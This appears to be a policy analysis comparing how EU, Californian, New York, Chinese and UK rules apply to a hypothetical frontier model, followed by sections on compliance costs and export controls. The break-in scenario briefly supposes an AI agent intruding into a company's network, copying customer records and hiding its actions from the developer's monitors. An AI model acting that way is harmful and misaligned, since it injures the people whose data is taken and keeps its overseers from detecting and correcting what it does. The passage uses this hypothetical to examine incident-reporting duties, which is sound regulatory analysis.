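At a steady rate, the training run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day and 10²⁶ on its thirtieth. The EU and the two states look at what the company plans to do, so these dates matter little. The Commission expects the company to estimate the total before the main run begins and then to send a notification. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, here 3.0 × 10²⁶, and explain the method. In California the company becomes a frontier developer when training starts, but it does not have to tell the state. In New York it must have filed its disclosure statement by then if any of the work happens there.

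Both states then require regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The default interval is three months, so the first summary could arrive just as the model goes on sale.

In the EU, whether the Act's duties apply depends on what the staff do with the model. If they use it to answer support requests from customers of the company's older European products, or to help make decisions that affect the rights of people in the EU, the Commission would probably consider it on the market, and the duties would apply from May. If the staff only test it, the company can rely on the exclusion for testing before release.

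Apollo Research argues that the Act can also apply when employees in the EU use the output of an internal system that runs abroad, so a few engineers in Munich might be enough to bring the system under the Act. But the provision behind this argument covers providers and deployers of AI systems, so it does not by itself establish that the separate duties for models also apply.

China requires nothing at either stage. AISI can ask to test the model, but the company can refuse. If the company agrees, it does not have to publish its American transparency report early, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not count sharing a model mainly for evaluation as deploying it. New York's law has the same exception.

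### Release and update

The company can release the model in Europe, the United States and Britain on the same day in August without anyone's permission, as long as its documents are ready. Releasing it in China that day would break Chinese rules, however safe the model was, unless the company had already completed the security assessment and the filings.

If the company also runs a chatbot, EU rules on AI systems apply to the chatbot. Wilson Sonsini explains that since August 2026, providers have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. China also requires labels, and a company can probably put the EU and Chinese labels on the same file.

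If the October update takes another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 7% of the original training compute, the Commission regards the result as the same model, because it treats everything the developer does after the main training run starts as part of one lifecycle. The company therefore revises its existing documentation and, if the risk has changed materially, its model report.

In California and New York, the company must publish a new transparency report if the update produces a "substantially modified version" of the model, and its own framework explains how it decides this. The same update could require a new public report in the United States but only a revised file in Brussels. A small change to the safeguards could require more in Brussels than in the United States if it affected the risk without being a substantial modification. China calls for a new internal assessment after an important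 update, and AISI can ask to test the model again.

### The break-in

On Monday 6 December 2027 the company discovers that the agent entered the German company's network and copied customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to about €2 million. The model is already on the market, so the company cannot use the exclusion for pre-release testing.

If the breach is serious, the code of practice gives the company until 11 December to send the AI Office a first report. The European Commission says national authorities should also receive reports where appropriate, which here probably means a German authority. If the theft of the records puts people at risk, EU data protection law normally gives the German company 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

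On these facts, the Californian company does not have to report anything to California or New York. That would change if its engineers found on 8 December that the model had hidden its actions from the company's monitoring in a way that points to a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This would be a critical safety incident in both states, and the company would have to report it to New York by 11 December and to California by 23 December.

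The reports can also affect each other. New York's 72 hours begin when the company has reason to believe a critical safety incident has happened. If the company tells the AI Office on 9 December that the model deceived its monitors, that report is evidence that the 72 hours had already begun. Giving a milder account in New York or California might break the law, since both states forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

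Officials' powers to share the reports differ. California's law lets officials send an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office can share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include German ones.

| Stage | EU | California and New York | China | What the UK can ask for |
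|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, February to April | Notify the Commission. In its view, managing systemic risk starts now. | Have a safety framework. New York also requires a disclosure statement. | Nothing | Information about the model |
| Internal use, May to July | All the duties if the use counts as placing the model on the market. Otherwise disputed. | Follow the framework and send summaries of internal risk assessments. | Nothing | A copy to test |
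| Release, August | Appoint a representative and have the documentation, copyright policy, training summary and model report ready. | Publish a transparency report. | Complete the assessment and filings before launch, then monitor users. | Early access, or a delay |
| Update, October | Revise the existing documents. | Publish a new report if the model is substantially modified. | Repeat the internal assessment if the update is important. | Another test |
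| Break-in, December | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious. | Report only if the deception comes to light: 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California. | Nothing, unless the Chinese service is involved | An account of what happened |

### Duplicated paperwork

Much of the work in the table is the same for different authorities. California and New York both require frameworks and transparency reports, which Morrison Foerster describes as identical. The wording of the laws differs slightly. California asks how a developer "approaches" each subject, while New York asks for a detailed description of how the developer "handles" it. A company that writes its documents to meet New York's requirements should satisfy both states. Both also accept a system card, the technical report that many developers already publish with a new model, if it contains the required information.

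The same framework could serve the EU if the company added the subjects that only the code of practice covers, such as harmful manipulation. The company could keep confidential details in a separate version for the AI Office. One outside evaluation could also support both the EU model report and the American transparency reports if the evaluator met the EU's standard of independence.

But combining the documents creates a legal risk, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company copies a promise about catastrophic risk from its European framework into its Californian one, the state's Attorney General may be able to enforce it. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer two documents, even though one would be cheaper.

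Little of this helps in China, where the assessment mostly concerns content. A careful record of the training data's sources would be useful in both places, because the EU wants a public summary of them and Chinese assessors sample each one.

### Different deadlines and definitions

A company can usually deal with different deadlines by meeting the earliest, but different definitions are harder to handle. The company in the example could avoid missing a required report by reporting every break-in to every authority, but New York's office can pass reports to the Attorney General, so a voluntary report may lead to an investigation that the company could have avoided. Different definitions therefore give companies a reason to report as little as each law allows.

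The rules also give each authority different information. In the first version of the break-in, the AI Office knows about it within days, while the company's home state may learn of it from the news.

### When obeying one law breaks another

In the example, the company can comply with EU, California and New York law at once by following the stricter rule where they differ. A true conflict is more likely with Chinese law, over content or data.

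Chinese rules forbid a chatbot from producing calls for separatism, for example. No EU or American law in the example requires it to produce them, so the company can comply with all three sets of rules by running a separate Chinese version. It could face legal trouble in the United States if it applied the Chinese limits to all its users. In an August 2025 letter, the chairman of the FTC warned large American technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government could break US consumer protection law. The letter was not a ruling and mainly concerned European and British rules, but the same reasoning would apply at least as well to China's.

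Data is a more serious problem because a separate version of the model does not solve it. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the Chinese government's approval. Suppose the company keeps its Chinese users' conversations in China and the AI Office demands them during an investigation. If the Chinese authorities refuse permission, the company must disobey either them or the AI Office.

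Accounting firms have already faced conflicting national rules. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest firms for withholding audit papers. The affiliates said Chinese law prevented them from handing the papers over. Four of them each paid $500,000 to settle in 2015, but the two countries did not agree on wider access for American inspectors until 2022.

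No case of this kind over the AI Act seems to have become public, but the Commission has had its powers for only four months. In the example, a true conflict arises only when a company operates in China and a foreign regulator wants data stored there. Such conflicts should therefore be rare, but a company could not resolve one with more effort or more lawyers.

### Does one authority accept another's checks?

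None of the laws in the example accepts another jurisdiction's approval in place of its own. A Chinese filing has no legal effect in the EU, and signing the EU's code does not satisfy California's law.

Both states can accept an equally strict federal standard for incident reports, which is the closest thing to recognition in either law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a developer using this option must still send New York a copy of each report when it reports to the federal authorities. California has no such condition. The provisions cover only incident reports, so the developer would still need its framework and transparency report. Neither state can designate a foreign law.

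The AI Act lets assessment bodies from outside the EU check high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but it has no similar provision for general-purpose models.

Shared testing methods may come sooner than legal recognition. Christoph describes an international network on AI measurement and evaluation that is working on common approaches to testing and documentation. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but not China. If AISI and the AI Office trusted the same test, a company could run it once and give the results to both, although each authority would still decide for itself whether the model was safe enough.

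### If a Chinese developer releases the weights

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains the same model and uploads its weights to a public repository, where anyone in Europe can download them. The Commission regards the developer, not the company that runs the repository, as the provider. The developer needs a European representative and must meet all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

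If the model had used only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a free and open-source licence would have removed the need for a representative and most of the documentation. The licence would have to let anyone, including large companies, use, change and share the model without paying.

It is harder to know whether the developer would cooperate. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. Such an order can restrict an app, but this one did not affect copies of DeepSeek's models that people were running themselves. The Hangzhou company would also have trouble tracking incidents. If somebody in Spain built an agent on the weights and it broke into the German company, the developer might first learn about it from the news.

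The representative could help avoid a conflict over data because it keeps the technical documentation in Europe, where the AI Office can get it without requesting anything stored in China. The Office would still have to request any internal test logs kept there.

If the developer ran a chatbot for Europeans, it would face a different data problem. Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mostly because the company had not shown that Europeans' data was adequately protected when staff in China accessed it remotely. TikTok could have kept those staff away from the data, so the rules did not truly conflict. A European company that runs the weights on its own servers does not have to send its users' conversations to China.

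In the United States, both states' laws could cover the Chinese developer if people there use the model, but their attorneys general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets. China requires little of a developer that only publishes weights, and AISI needs the developer's consent only if it tests the model before release.

### If a small European firm modifies the model

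Suppose instead that a firm of 30 people in Lyon adapts the Californian model to handle insurance claims. Under the Commission's one-third rule, the firm would become the provider of a new model only if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP for the adaptation. Under the Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chips, that is about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost more than $100 million at $2 an hour. If the Californian company kept its training compute secret and the firm could not estimate it, the limit would fall to about $4 million of computing, still a large sum for a firm of that size.

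So the firm normally has duties only for its insurance product. If it fine-tunes the model through the Californian company's API, it is even less likely to count as the provider, because the Commission looks partly at who controls the weights.

The firm faces a much greater danger if the developer has excluded the EU. If the firm gets the model from a reseller in Canada and builds it into a product for French insurers, it could become the provider of a model with systemic risk without having modified it. A firm of this size could hardly meet the resulting duties, so it would have to choose another model. The exclusion protects the developer by moving the duties to a company far less able to carry them out.

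California's and New York's rules probably would not apply to the firm. Its adapted model still counts as a frontier model because of the original training, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing to train the model. The firm has used only a tiny fraction of that amount.

Complying with the rules in China would be harder for the firm than for a Chinese start-up that builds on an approved model and only has to register locally. If the Californian developer has never filed its model in China, the firm would have to go through the full process, including tests of training data it has never seen.

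## How developers adapt to conflicting rules

The Californian company in the last example tried to comply with every law it met, but real developers often respond differently. Some launch late in one region, stay out of a country or use a local partner's model there, and most lobby for countries to adopt matching rules. Safety rules have divided the market less than export controls, which both the United States and China moved to tighten in the autumn of 2026.

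### One standard everywhere

Anthropic reuses much of its compliance work across several laws. In July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's code of practice, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). That December it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, which it says also serves "other regulatory requirements". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53.

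Anthropic has kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it thinks developers should do, even where that differs from the law. This is probably prudent, because it keeps the more ambitious promises out of the document that Anthropic publishes to comply with California law.

Other developers can copy a similar approach from a template. METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) for an imaginary frontier developer. It draws mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's code and secondarily on companies' existing policies. A developer that started from it would adopt a largely European standard even if it were writing its framework for California.

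Meta refused to sign the code, but it has its own safety framework, which it updated the same month. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table from an American campaign group, compares eight developers with the code's measures. It lists published frameworks for Meta and four other Western companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Meta therefore seems to object more to the EU's version of a safety framework than to having one.

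### Late and missing products in Europe

Companies have held back several AI products from the EU. At the time, companies and regulators mostly cited laws other than AI regulation, though people often blame "AI regulation" in every case.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal reason given |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Opened in July 2023, two months after about 180 other countries and territories | Privacy |
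| Meta AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | Privacy |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | Meta's licence of September 2024 excluded people and companies based in the EU | Mostly privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived at the end of March 2025, five months after the US launch | Competition |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | Arrived in February 2025, under three months after the US launch | No specific law |
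| Apple's live translation through AirPods | Arrived in December 2025, three months after the US launch | Competition |

The AI Act's duties for foundation models did not cause the delays in any of these cases. All but the last began before those duties applied, so the table shows that the best-known delays have other causes, but not that the Act causes no delays. The stated reasons also may not be fully reliable. For example, Apple was fighting the EU's competition rules at the time, and every missing feature helped its argument.

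Most of the delays lasted a few months, but the exclusion in Meta's licence had a longer effect. It restricted developers based in the EU but did not apply to people who only used a product containing the model. A Canadian company could build an app on Llama 3.2 and offer it to customers in Paris, but a Parisian start-up could not build the same app. Meta repeated the exclusion for its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

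### Staying out of a market

The leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in China, partly because of Chinese approval rules and partly because the companies restrict access themselves. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API requests from China. In September 2025 Anthropic, for reasons of national security, barred companies more than half owned by Chinese interests, wherever they operate. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is far more than any fine available under California's law.

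DeepSeek's unplanned troubles in Europe are the nearest Chinese equivalent. After Italy's order of January 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked the company either to withdraw its app or to stop unlawfully sending users' data to China. It did neither, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The following month, the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state administration. Australia and Taiwan had already banned them from government systems. These governments and regulators acted on privacy or security grounds, not under the AI Act.

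DeepSeek has sometimes chosen to adapt to regulators' demands. South Korea suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 over privacy concerns, and the app returned in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. DeepSeek later promised Italy's competition authority clearer warnings that its answers can be wrong, and the authority closed its case. A regulator therefore has a reasonable chance of getting a foreign app changed.

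### Using a local partner

A foreign company that wants AI features in China can use a Chinese company's model that regulators have already approved. Samsung used Baidu's model in the Chinese version of its Galaxy S24 phones in 2024. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that his company would supply AI for iPhones sold in China. Tesla's cars in China have a voice assistant based on models from DeepSeek and ByteDance, whereas American Teslas use Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI.

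Partnering with a model developer works well for a company that sells phones or cars, because it needs a model but not a particular one. It doesn't help OpenAI, whose product is the model. A partnership also means the same phone may give different answers to a political question in Shanghai and Chicago, and the phone maker depends on its partner's safety tests.

### Lobbying for rules that match

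In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. California's SB 53 did not go that far. OpenAI has since proposed copying state rules into federal law, and Anthropic has drafted its own bill.

Anthropic had already asked for a federal framework when it endorsed SB 53, which it praised for leaving developers some flexibility and exempting smaller companies. Many companies want one national rule but disagree about how strict it should be, and they have spent heavily on campaigning over it. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes separate state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours stronger safeguards.

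The chief executives of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU in July 2025 to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. Mistral also signed the code of practice that summer, so it was preparing to comply while lobbying for a delay. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk uses but kept the timetable for foundation models.

### What compliance costs

The most quoted estimates of compliance costs come from a 2021 study that the European Commission paid for. The think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, took a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, estimated how long staff would need for each task in the draft Act, and multiplied the hours by a wage. The total was €29,277, or 17% of the development cost, for a high-risk system whose maker did none of this work already. A company without a quality management system would need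 another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, which is probably the source of DIGITALEUROPE's figure of well over €300,000.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from large technology companies, used the study to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers from the CEPS team objected that the study's 17% cost estimate applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. If a tenth of AI spending goes on high-risk systems, even the full 17% would add only 1.7% to total AI spending.

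Neither estimate covers foundation models, because the 2021 draft had no rules for them, and the big developers do not publish what the code of practice costs them. If the Californian company from the last example employed 50 people full-time on safety rules at $400,000 each, it would spend roughly $20 million a year, or 1% of its revenue. Renting the chips for its one training run would cost about $340 million at $2 per chip-hour. The company would notice the extra $20 million, but would not base its decision to train the model on it.

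A firm with revenue of $20 million could not afford the same team at all. Most compliance costs are fixed, so small firms pay a larger share of their income whenever a rule covers them. The best evidence comes from the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018:

- Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that it drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and that the number of new ones fell by half.
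- Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites soon used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated.

Some of the lost apps may have been ones that nobody should miss, but the effect on competition is a fair warning.

The rules for frontier models mostly avoid this problem because they exempt small developers. A small firm is more likely to be affected indirectly. It may have to document a product built on another company's model, which is the scenario behind the DIGITALEUROPE figure, or it may find that a developer has excluded its region, as Meta did.

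### Is there a Brussels effect?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU standards spread through the market. A company that wants European customers has to meet EU rules, and it may then apply them everywhere because making two versions costs more. Bradford's conditions for the effect include a large market, strict rules, regulators able to enforce them, and a product that is hard to split into separate versions for different markets.

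Foundation models only partly meet the last condition, because a developer does some of the work once per model and can vary the rest by country. The effect should therefore be strong for testing and security but weak for almost everything a user sees.

The evidence fits this fairly well. Five large developers have signed the whole code, METR's template is built around it, and the European market seems to be part of the attraction. In its statement on signing, Anthropic cited an analysis that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* treats this as a financial reason to keep access to Europe. The delayed products show that companies can split their services by region without much difficulty.

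It's harder to show that Europe caused the safety practices. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, almost two years before the code was finished, and the code's drafters borrowed from such policies. California also contributed, since Anthropic wrote its compliance framework for SB 53. The EU has probably made existing practices more detailed and harder to abandon, but it's much too strong to say that American developers test their models because of the EU.

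### The American rule on renting chips

A developer can meet a safety rule by doing more work, such as writing documentation, but it can't make up for chips this way if a government withholds them through export controls.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it relaxed its policy in January 2026. The Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began considering applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists independent testing in the United States among the conditions. The chips would presumably face a 25% tariff when they arrived for those tests, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

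Chinese developers could also rent American chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

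"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. At half their top speed, 750 H100s would take about ten months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than 25 years to train the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP model in the last example. Developers who stay within the limit can therefore do research and train small models, but not frontier models.

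Several details make the rule hard to avoid. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers would need a licence before renting most of them to a Chinese developer. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

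Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt, so a Chinese video app could rent thousands of chips to choose clips for its users but not to train a chatbot. Because the same chips can do both jobs, the data centre's operator has to find out what its customer is doing. This is another kind of monitoring duty, and it applies to companies that may know very little about AI models.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia the week Washington announced the rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the gap between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year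 or more. Moonshot's rival Z.ai had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November, but may now have to wait until 2027.

One of the sources blamed that delay on both the rule and OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against distillation, which stop rivals from training on their models' answers. Z.ai has also adapted by releasing a smaller model on 23 November, with 750 billion parameters, that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to hurt in the short term but give Beijing another reason to develop its own chips faster.

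### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed to control exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require companies to get permission to export the other 26. The banned group includes the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times.

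Rong (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, gives the tests for restricted models. A model is covered if it meets any of these:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank in the world's top ten.

The first figure matches California's, but its purpose here is to keep technology in the country. The third would adjust automatically as models improve, but a developer might need someone else's ranking to find out whether its model was covered.

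The proposals have wide exemptions, which cover access through an API, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports, and technology that is already public. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but their open versions would stay free to use. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also that large, but it is closed. A bank in Singapore could still use ERNIE 5.0 over the internet, but Baidu would probably need permission to install the model on the bank's own computers.

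The controls also affect who can own a Chinese AI company. Manus, which makes a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, China's planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus said it was independent again. Rong thinks the case helped produce the new draft. Moving abroad now looks like a much less reliable way for a Chinese developer to escape both countries' restrictions.

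China's commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) says a control is usually not a ban, but companies must register exports at once, even before the list is final. A trade lawyer adds that registration can apply to investments and company sales as well as technology transfers.

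China proposes to restrict its best unpublished models, while the United States now restricts exports of chips but not of model weights. The November US rule formally removed the control on weights, which President Biden's administration had introduced in January 2025 and nobody had ever enforced.

### Chinese models inside American companies

American companies have been adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap and easy to adapt. In July, Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that the release of Kimi K3 had set off a debate in Silicon Valley about banning such models. On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of the committees' seven-month joint investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

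The investigators found that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how far the models have spread.

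The chairmen compare this with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They want the government to find out which models companies are running and to support an American alternative. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removing the models could take years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash estimates that removing one model built into a larger system would take six months, which is a real burden but much smaller than replacing a phone network. The chairmen have a stronger argument that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, since anyone can rename it and build it into another product.

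Their security argument has a gap, because criminals could still download any powerful open-weight model if Airbnb stopped using Qwen. They point out that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks this autumn reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, and they warn that Z.ai's newest open model can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Both are good reasons to worry about such models.

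Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the investigation political and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their point about costs is consistent with the chairmen's own finding that no American model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. The report does not change any law, and the chairmen who wrote it lose their posts in January.

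| Measure | Effect on a Chinese developer | Effect on an American company |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on renting chips, in force | It can rent little frontier-scale computing abroad unless the data centre gets a licence. | Chip sellers and cloud companies must check their customers. Its own developers face less competition for chips. |
| China's draft export controls | It may need permission to install a closed top model abroad or sell itself to a foreign buyer. | It can still use Chinese APIs and open weights but will struggle to buy a Chinese AI company. |
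| House chairmen's report, not binding | Nothing yet. It could lose American users, few of whom pay it. | Nothing yet. A company that uses Chinese models may have to list or replace them. |

### More paperwork, or separate blocs?

Differing safety rules have so far mostly meant more paperwork for developers that work in Europe, the United States and Britain. Companies that can pay for a large training run can afford the legal work. Nearly all the products in the table of delays arrived within a year.

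Developers in the United States and China are separated by more than paperwork. American developers don't sell their chatbots in China, Chinese developers are losing access to American chips, and the Chinese government has cancelled an American purchase of a Chinese-founded company. Safety rules caused very little of this, and the chip restrictions would still apply even if both countries adopted identical safety laws.

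But these companies trade much more than they would in two separate blocs. Airbnb uses a Chinese model to answer customers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' answers to train Chinese ones. Chinese buyers can still apply for some Nvidia chips. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), even the two governments were making progress on a system to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents when Beijing published its draft.

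The bloc theory is mostly right about chips, closed models and ownership, but mostly wrong about open weights, which are the main way Chinese AI reaches the rest of the world. Either side could change that. The House chairmen say that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, the exemption for public technology would no longer cover new models, and a company like DoorDash would have to choose between an API run by a Chinese company and a more expensive American model.
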